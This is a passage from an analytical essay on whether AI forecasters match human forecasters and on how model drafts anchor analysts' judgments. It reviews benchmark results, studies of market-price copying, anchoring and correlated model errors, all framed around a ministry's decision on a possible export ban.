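Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup that is open to everyone. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. But a high rank in a cup can overstate an entrant's skill. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

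### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament project, rejected the claim of parity in July. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose business if an $8 forecast were as good. That is a reason to check its arguments, most of which can be checked.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with a July 2024 snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did. The company also thinks many of the "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas its clients bring it novel risks with little data.

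The most serious objection to letting AI forecast alone is that the models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model that copied the price would appear skilled without adding anything to what people could already look up.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster only matched the market. According to its explanations, the AI relied heavily on market trackers. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for example in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and the market-implied probability was a little over 90%. That example is weak evidence because a 92% forecast already has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, so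 certainty improved their score very little. They would have received the worst possible score if the Fed had held rates steady.

Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was out of date within six weeks, when Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reported the spring result on 2 September.

### Did anyone beat the market price?

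In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the charge that AI forecasters copy the market price, using 423,396 market forecasts from ForecastBench. The benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from each entrant's, so an entrant that submits the market price has an adjusted score of about zero. An entrant that improves on the market price scores below zero.

Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, which was necessary because some entrants without skill will look skilled by luck. About 90 entrants might have been truly no better or worse than the market, and roughly two of those would appear to beat it by chance. Before the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were the only two that appeared to beat it.

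Those two deserve more credit than a random pair would, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks before Dominus ran the tests. He didn't find them by searching through 527 results. The index for market questions in August shows how much each added.

| Market-question forecasts | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
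| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Cassi AI's system scored well above what copying the market price alone would achieve, so copying doesn't explain its result. Copying may explain other results, since one of the leading anonymous entries had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus cautions, though, that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that anyone copied it. The superforecasters also had the price, and some cited it in their reasoning, so Good Judgment's objection applies to them too.

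He also found that scores on the published index can mislead when compared across dates, because they depend on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. As later questions proved harder, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly put them ahead of the best machine by 80.3 to 75.8. Comparing that 75.8 with the best machine's August score of 76.6 would badly understate its improvement. The shift moves all scores on the same date together, so it didn't cause the best machine to overtake the superforecasters.

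The second row of the table should worry a ministry. There is probably no market on whether this neighbour will ban exports of this mineral, and without a market price the baseline models did barely better than chance. Those models had no search tools or scaffold, however, so the drop overstates how much accuracy a system like Cassi AI's would lose. For questions that do have a liquid market, the table supports starting from the price and requiring evidence before paying a person or an AI to depart from it.

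### Which objections survive the Metaculus matches

The matches avoid the problem of the frozen baseline because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season, and the gap between them almost vanished. The bots also couldn't have copied the professionals' forecasts, because they couldn't see them. A bot with web search could still look up a price on another platform, but so could a professional. If both sides did, their near-tie shows that they used public information about equally well, which is most of what the ministry needs from a forecaster.

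Other objections still partly hold. Metaculus forms its teams by combining individual forecasts, so the series doesn't isolate what people gain by sharing evidence and arguing, which is where Good Judgment expects humans to outperform AI. It also scores only the forecast in place at one moment, so forecasters get no extra credit for revising skilfully over months. And the questions resolve within months, whereas clients often ask about events years away, or about what would happen if they acted.

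A panel of superforecasters who discuss each question might still beat any bot, as Good Judgment argues, but few ministries have one. The ministry's ten analysts are not such a panel, and the ordinary person scores far below the best machines on ForecastBench. The analysts probably know the neighbour better than an ordinary person does. The ministry could test whether that makes up the difference, at almost no cost, by having its analysts and an AI forecaster answer the same fifty short questions separately and scoring both.

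AI may not get much further ahead of human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted, as Astral Codex Ten reports, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the outcome is chance and people are already close to the limit. Results so far fit that prediction, but they also fit AI that is still improving and happens to be passing human level now. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, expected in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, about six months behind the specialised systems, would match top humans by the end of the year. If the limit is real, the case for letting AI forecast alone rests on price and speed.

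The case for letting AI forecast alone is still strong. A €40 million decision can justify a human panel, but a ministry has hundreds of smaller concerns that will never get one. The ministry could also rerun a cheap AI forecast every morning and look into any sudden jump.

Harford objects that forecasting produces more than a number. People who work through a question together learn what the outcome depends on, much as drafting an essay teaches more than requesting one. He cites work by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. The ministry needs the understanding that comes from forecasting, because someone there must be able to answer if a minister asks why the figure is 25%, or what would push it above 40%. De Neufville agrees that a decision-maker can do little with a bare probability, but thinks AI can help here too, by answering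 follow-up questions that would be too slow and expensive to put to a human team.

Neither of them says that analysts must adjust the probability to understand it. The ministry could have its analysts write down what they expect and why, without changing the forecaster's figure, and keep both on file until the end of the year.

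## Does seeing the model's draft first distort judgment?

If the ministry's analysts write down what they expect the neighbour to do, someone has to decide whether they do so before or after reading the AI's draft. A model draft is any answer, estimate or written analysis that a language model produces before the analyst has finished their own. Suppose the draft puts the chance of a ban at 55%, treats the whole dispute as one over mining royalties, and runs to four confident paragraphs. An analyst who reads it first may end up closer to 55% than the evidence warrants, and may spend the morning on royalties and never look into the export inspectors. The fluent writing may also lead the analyst to trust both the estimate and the royalties theory more than they should.

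Distinguishing these effects is useful because a team can remove one and leave the others. If the ministry deleted the 55% figure, its analysts would still be thinking about royalties.

### The number

People often change their answer when an AI's answer differs. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces, decided whether the group was more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3% of those where it matched.

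People also seem to be swayed by an AI's suggestion about as often when it is wrong as when it is right. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. They gave up a right answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong (94 of 203), and corrected a wrong answer 42% of the time when the AI was right (200 of 481). Their accuracy still rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, because the AI was right on 77.5% of the questions.

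In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged a defendant's guilt in a case where the AI's assessment was wrong. Those who judged before seeing the assessment were more accurate than those who judged afterwards (p < 0.001). This confirms that wrong advice does harm, but it's a weak argument for judging first, because advice can't mislead people who haven't seen it. It also matters whether they would have kept their answer after seeing the advice. In the diabetes experiment, nearly half of those with a right answer changed it.

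*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithmic advice, suggests that advice often has little influence. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases, and several studies of working judges report that they often override recommendations. If the 7% includes cases where the advice matched what the person already thought, it understates the influence of the advice. For example, if the two differed in a fifth of cases, people would have changed their predictions in about a third of the disagreements, much like in the experiment with the faces. The studies of judges are better evidence that people who make the same kind of decision every day can stick to their own judgment. That may not apply to the ministry's analysts, who know their subject but don't judge an export ban every day.

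### What the draft leaves out

An analyst can notice and question a number in a model's draft more easily than an omission. The best evidence on omissions comes from experiments in which people wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the first large one, in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely as unassisted writers to agree with that side in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

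In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,291 of those writing sessions to find out how this happens. They also interviewed 19 new people while replaying the recording of what each had just written. The assistant, built on a GPT-3 model, offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Writers who had paused to think read its suggestion instead, and began asking themselves whether they agreed with it rather than what they thought. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

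That writer's experience is the one an analyst should worry about. An analyst could check every sentence in the ministry's draft and find them all true, yet the draft would still have determined which facts the analyst thought about.

In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text, about half of it in the writers' own words. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it. This must be partly because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. But the groups with opposite assistants also wrote about different topics, and writers with either assistant covered a narrower range than those with none. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote about its topic to rebut it, as an analyst might spend a page disputing the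 royalties theory.

Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading and judging its suggestions took up much of the time they would have spent composing.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in which participants' attitudes on political and social issues also moved towards the position of the assistant they had used. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, and warning people about the bias, before or after, made no difference. A line at the top of the ministry's draft saying that AI can make mistakes would therefore probably achieve little.

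In all these experiments the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, and they measured opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. An ordinary model's slant on a mineral dispute is probably milder. It is also accidental, so nobody at the ministry would know its direction.

### Fluent prose

Some of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed took the model's good prose as a sign that it knew the topic. One said its vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic. After about four sentences, this writer began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Interviews with 19 people can show that this happens but not how often.

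Experiments on AI explanations come closest to measuring whether seeing a model's draft first distorts judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. A written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy improved, as expected from deferring more often to an AI that accurate, but they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

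Explanations that are easy to check can help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided. In an hour, an analyst can check the list behind the ministry draft's claim that two of eleven earlier disputes ended in a ban. For a claim that the neighbour's cabinet is divided, the analyst has little to go on except how convincing the sentence sounds.

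None of these experiments compared polished and rough versions of the same content, so the evidence that fluency alone influences judgment is weaker than the evidence that a number or a framing does.

### Who should go first

A draft that pulls people towards its answers will help them if those answers are usually better than their own. Everyone in the diabetes experiment answered alone first, so it can't show what happens when the AI goes first, but a randomised trial with doctors can. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a GPT-4 system instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down answers using ordinary medical references, then gave the model the case and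 their answers before revising them. Graders scored all the answers without knowing where they came from.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance (its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). So the best trial of the two orders doesn't support the idea that seeing the draft first makes individuals less accurate. If anything, seeing it first seems to have helped, probably because the model alone was 12 points better than the doctors alone.

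Everett and colleagues scored doctors one at a time, though, and the ministry needs one figure from ten analysts. When those analysts gave a draft two-thirds of the weight, and the draft was no better than one of them, the error variance of their average rose from 0.10 to 0.46. A better draft changes the sum. Suppose the draft is as accurate as the average of all ten analysts, with an error variance of 0.10, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If everyone reads it first and gives it two-thirds of the weight, the variance of the team's average is

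$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.10 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.10 = 0.056$$

If they keep their own figures and the ministry averages the team's result equally with the draft, it is 0.050. The order then hardly matters, but it matters a great deal with a poor draft. The ministry can't tell whether its draft is poor unless it has some forecasts that the draft didn't influence.

### The Berkeley pilot

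In Ming's pilot in Berkeley, people who used AI to check a guess they had already made did worst of all, which counts against the idea that forming your own view first better protects your judgment. Teams of three each forecast ten questions, drawn from 30 live contracts on the prediction market Polymarket that would resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 had one of four language models. Every member entered a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three styles by how they had worked. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

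| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Checked a prior guess with the AI ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |
| Everyone with AI, averaged from the three styles | 42 | 13.6 |
| AI alone, average of the four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

Ming calls the pilot preliminary, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. Nobody assigned participants their styles, so the table can't show that reasoning back and forth with the model makes people accurate. Curious and humble people may both forecast well and argue with their model. Ming also doesn't report whether the people who sorted participants into styles knew their scores. The difference between everyone with AI and everyone without it is small (13.6 against 14.7), and the sorting can't distort that comparison.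 Both groups did far worse than the model's forecast alone.

The nine people in each of the two extreme groups are not independent cases, because teammates worked together on the same questions. Each group could come from as few as three teams, and one confident mistake shared by a team could ruin all its members' scores. Something like that must have happened to the people who checked a guess, because their score of 31.7 is worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

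The scores also vary less than they should from luck alone. For the 35 people without AI, the 95% interval runs from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that individual scores typically differed from the mean by only about 0.9 points. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% would average 16, and on ten questions chance would typically move that score by 7 or 8 points in either direction. Ming acknowledges the low variance and relies on tests that depend less on it, but doesn't explain the cause. Ming also dropped one participant whose Brier score was slightly below zero, which is impossible for a mean of squares and suggests a fault in the data.

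Two of Ming's descriptions don't fit the numbers. People who simply copied a model should have scored about 5.5, so those who scored 10.4 were doing something else as well. Lower scores are better, so a score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though Ming says it matches or exceeds it.

A separate group of 30 worked with a weak open model that Ming had retuned to ask questions instead of giving answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 9 of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4). The nine in this group scored 4.2. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answer scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 to 2 out of 10. If withholding answers makes a few people think harder but deprives everyone else of a good forecast, a ministry with a strong model would be worse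 off doing it.

### Why committing first may not protect accuracy

The pilot is weak evidence on its own, but other studies support it. The executives who became less accurate after consulting ChatGPT had also recorded a forecast beforehand, and the people who abandoned 94 correct answers about diabetic meals had answered first too. Many experiments on human–AI decisions use the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as an initial prediction, then AI advice, then a final decision. Much of the evidence that people follow bad advice therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer.

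Checking a guess against the model could backfire if the analyst tells the model the guess and the model repeats it. This happened to the doctors who went first. They pasted their answers in along with the case, although Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where the model went first. So many of the doctors who thought they were getting a second opinion were partly getting their own back, and could easily have taken the match as confirmation.

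Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the same weakness in much newer models that could search for evidence. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question with a known answer, so that models could not rely on memory. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) lost no accuracy. Telling models to look for opposing evidence did not reliably solve the problem, since some opened more of it and still became less accurate.

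The first document a model reads can also sway its answer, even when the user suggests nothing. Xiao and Yu gave each model a first page of search results with one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral, and changed only which came first. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth had too many missing responses to tell. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start and did no searching, the order made no detectable difference in nine of the ten.

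The reason differed from model to model. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document that supported the right one, but it often failed to open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but then still chose the wrong answer 66% of the time. The documents were only about 17 words long and the models could search or open documents only three times, so the effect may be smaller in a long research run. In tests of six small, older models, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that models can drift even towards a meaningless number in the prompt.

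The draft's 55% may therefore partly reflect which news story a search engine happened to rank first, and everyone who opens the draft is exposed to that arbitrary influence. The analysts can avoid adding more bias by keeping their own figures out of the prompt and asking the question neutrally instead of asking the model to confirm a ban.

An independent first judgment, an estimate that a person records before seeing anyone else's, protects the diversity of the team's opinions if the ministry uses it. If the ten analysts write down a figure first, then move two-thirds of the way towards a draft that is no more accurate than one analyst's estimate, and the ministry averages the revised figures, the error variance is still 0.46. With a weight of one-third, closer to what people usually give advice, it is 0.16. The ministry gets 0.09 only if it averages the original figures and counts the draft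 as an eleventh opinion. The first figures are therefore worth collecting even if most of the analysts later change their minds.

### Other ways to weaken the pull

Other remedies are meant to change what the analyst sees or how the analyst uses it. They differ in which parts of the draft people see before they have formed a view.

| Remedy | Does the analyst see the draft's number before judging? | Does the analyst see its framing? |
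|---|---|---|
| Record an independent first judgment | No | No |
| Delay access to the AI | No | No |
| Show evidence without a conclusion | No | Yes, through the choice of evidence |
| Split the task | Only for parts of the question | Yes, through the choice of parts |
| Show rival drafts | Yes, several numbers | Yes, several framings |

Delaying access gives people time to think but doesn't make them write anything down, so the team has no record of what they thought. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites research in mathematics education in which late access to a model worked better than early access, but treats the best timing for critical thinking as an open question. It also cites work showing that people reason worse and rely on rules of thumb when time is short. An analyst with an hour before a minister's meeting may gain little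 from an AI that becomes available after 40 minutes.

Showing evidence without a conclusion hides the 55% but leaves the framing in place, because a person or a model has chosen the evidence. Ming's answer-withholding model takes a similar approach, and its results were discouraging. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people shown partial AI solutions relied less on wrong answers than people whose AI gave no explanation, though partial solutions worked less well than complete ones. For the ministry, a list of dated facts for and against a ban, each with its source, would at least be easy to check. None of these experiments compared such a list with a finished draft on a forecasting question.

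Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested both rival answers and split tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They picked questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception in a conversation. On the 122 questions in the comparison, people recruited online got 28.4% right without help, and the model got 37.7%. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, got 38.3%.

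Most of that improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on the ones it had got wrong (p = 0.213). The 12-point gap could still be chance, since its standard error is about 8 points, judging from the two p-values. People fixed on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. So adding a rival answer lower down the page does little to offset the one at the top, though the ministry could show each analyst the drafts in a different order.

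In the split version, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts, answered them, and passed the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, to people. The model then assembled the final answer. People's gains no longer depended on whether the model had been right. Xu and colleagues think this is because people didn't see the model's answers, but they describe a method in which people saw its proposed answer to every part. If that description is right, the change came from splitting the questions, not from hiding the answers.

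Splitting raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but lowered them by 41.7 on a set of graduate-level science questions and made no difference on deception. In the deception questions, the model had divided the conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, so no part covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A model that split the ministry's question into law, budget and revenue would leave out the inspectors in the same way. The analysts should therefore draw up the list of parts themselves and let the model work on it.

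Rival drafts can also mislead people when they agree. In the experiment on used cars, Mishra and colleagues showed some people the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two matched, people followed the AI more, although it was right 75% of the time whether they matched or not. When the two conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. The ministry could require someone to explain in writing why one draft puts the chance of a ban at 25% and another at 55% before anyone settles on a figure.

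Cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people engage before they can accept an answer, have a mixed record. AI Watchdog cites research on single-decision tasks in which committing to an answer first reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, where three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

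The kind of step seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Making them examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance more than the other steps tested, without adding to their mental load. An analyst could do the same with a draft by asking what would have to be true for the royalties theory to explain the inspectors. Participants thought a step built on "what if" questions was more helpful, so the ministry shouldn't choose a step by asking its analysts which they prefer.

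## Do several models, or several people using one model, count as separate opinions?

If the ministry's analysts all use the same assistant, their views can converge without the analysts meeting. Suppose each of the ten privately asks it about the export ban. Each time, it runs a similar search, opens mostly the same news stories and describes the dispute as one over mining royalties. Each analyst reads a slightly different answer, finds it reasonable and shifts their view towards it. By Friday, all ten estimates lie between 45% and 55%, and nearly every note mentions royalties.

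Janis's explanation of why groups converge doesn't apply to these analysts because, unlike the groups he studied, they have no leaders, loyalties or colleagues who discourage doubt. But the minister still gets agreement that nobody has tested against the alternatives. Such agreement is harder to spot than groupthink in a meeting, because ten people who worked in separate rooms look independent.

The ministry could give its analysts AI assistants from different companies. Suppose every assistant is as accurate as one analyst, and each analyst gives their assistant's estimate a third of the weight. If all the analysts share one assistant, the error variance of the team's average is 16% of a single analyst's, compared with 10% without assistants. With three assistants, it is 11% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, but 15% if the correlation is 0.9, which is barely better than sharing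 one. So the ministry needs to know how similar different models' errors are.

### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for one probability on each of 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The mean correlation of these errors between models was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with noise, and contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing a 2014 paper.

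The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors on a question contain the same outcome. Take two forecasters whose forecasts f are unrelated to each other and to the outcome o. Suppose the forecasts have a variance of 0.04 (they typically stray 20 points from their mean) and the outcomes a variance of 0.24 (40% of the events happen). Then

$$\text{corr}(f_1 - o,\; f_2 - o) = \frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(o)} = \frac{0.24}{0.04 + 0.24} = 0.86$$

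Two people picking numbers at random would therefore look more alike than Spiro's models. Even if both forecasters were perfectly calibrated and relied on entirely separate information, the correlation between their errors would be (0.24 − 0.08) / (0.24 − 0.04) = 0.80.

The models may still share a slant, but the 0.77 figure is not evidence of it. Comparing that figure with human ones is also invalid unless the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions. Spiro could have run the calculation for individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions, and the result would probably have been high as well.

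The figure does correctly imply that averaging the three models would barely improve their Brier scores. Much of the Brier score on a one-off event is luck, which averaging cannot remove, however varied the panel. The ministry cares about a different error, the gap between a forecast and the probability that the evidence supports. Nobody can observe that gap, so researchers have to estimate its correlation across models indirectly.

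Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had drifted towards the models, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models, but its movement towards the true outcome explained the shift, and the models' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). The test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size about three times in four.

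The timing would have been a problem even with a larger sample. Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and measured the "pull" using models that came out later. The crowd also had little reason to defer to the models, since its Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether analysts who now consult a strong assistant every day drift towards it.

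### Better measures of shared error

One way to test whether two models count as separate opinions is to measure how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built them. Exceeding the random rate is easy, though, because some wrong answers tempt everyone, including people.

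In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. A model was counted as wrong when it differed from the majority of the 100 people who had already judged that pair. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Some of that could arise because certain pairs are hard for everybody, but when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the correlation was only 0.06.

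The variance formula turns a correlation into an effective number of opinions, the number of independent judges who would be worth as much as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

With r at 0.39, adding more models could never raise the effective number of independent opinions above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli found 2.4 and 2.5 on two similar datasets. The figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people were more independent than the models but still well short of fully independent.

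Agreement among all nine models was weaker evidence than it looked. They all gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. The panel also did no better overall than its best member. On the main dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, but the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on the other two. People often disagree about these sentences, so an "error" sometimes means only that a model read one differently from most people.

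Choosing models from different families helps less than the drop in error correlation suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an analysis of only false claims, so the correct answer was always the same. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% of the time against 9.8%).

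In forecasting, the best recent evidence compares models' forecasts directly with one another, so the outcome can't make the models look more alike than they are. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among these models.

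The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Dropping it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, without confidence intervals, so the ranking could change on new questions. The ministry can still copy the method by adding the model whose forecasts differ most from those of the models it already uses, provided the new model is about as accurate.

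### When models confer

A ministry with three models could let them read each other's forecasts before averaging them. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this in December 2025 on 202 Metaculus questions with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Groups of three forecast separately, read one another's probabilities and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups had one copy of each model, and others had three copies of the same model. Forecasts were scored by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily; lower scores are better.

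| | Before conferring | After conferring | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, same background facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models, different background facts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model, same background facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model, different background facts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Conferring improved the mixed groups by about 4% and didn't help groups of identical models. Only one of the four tests was significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for multiple testing. The evidence for a difference between mixed and identical groups is somewhat stronger. When given the same facts, their changes differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error implied by the reported t-values. The mixed groups were already ahead by 0.024 before conferring, so using different models gained as much as letting them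 talk.

Schneider and Schramm expected the groups whose members had different facts to gain most, because their members could share information. But the facts, which a model had summarised from Metaculus comments, didn't improve the forecasts even when a model had all of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether models pool useful information.

### When one person consults several models

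An analyst can also consult several assistants and count their votes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people predicted incomes, reoffending and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy over one on the income and dating questions, but five did not.

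When an adviser panel disagreed with someone's first answer, how often that person switched depended on how united the panel was. With five advisers, the shares were:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five advisers agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four agree, one dissents | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three agree, two dissent | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser clearly reduced conformity on the reoffending and dating questions, but the drop on the income questions could be due to chance. Among people who saw three advisers on the income questions and started with the right answer, 21% kept it when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them.

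Unanimous panels were also right more often, so following them was partly sensible. On the reoffending questions, people who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of five ended up right 67% of the time, compared with 37% when one panel member dissented. Dissent makes people rely less on good advice as well as bad. A 3–2 split did not significantly improve accuracy.

The advisers were simple decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Agreement among the five was therefore weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be, and much the same is true of language models with similar training. An analyst who sees three assistants agree on 55% should ask how often they have been wrong together and whether they cite the same news story.

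### Giving each reader different evidence

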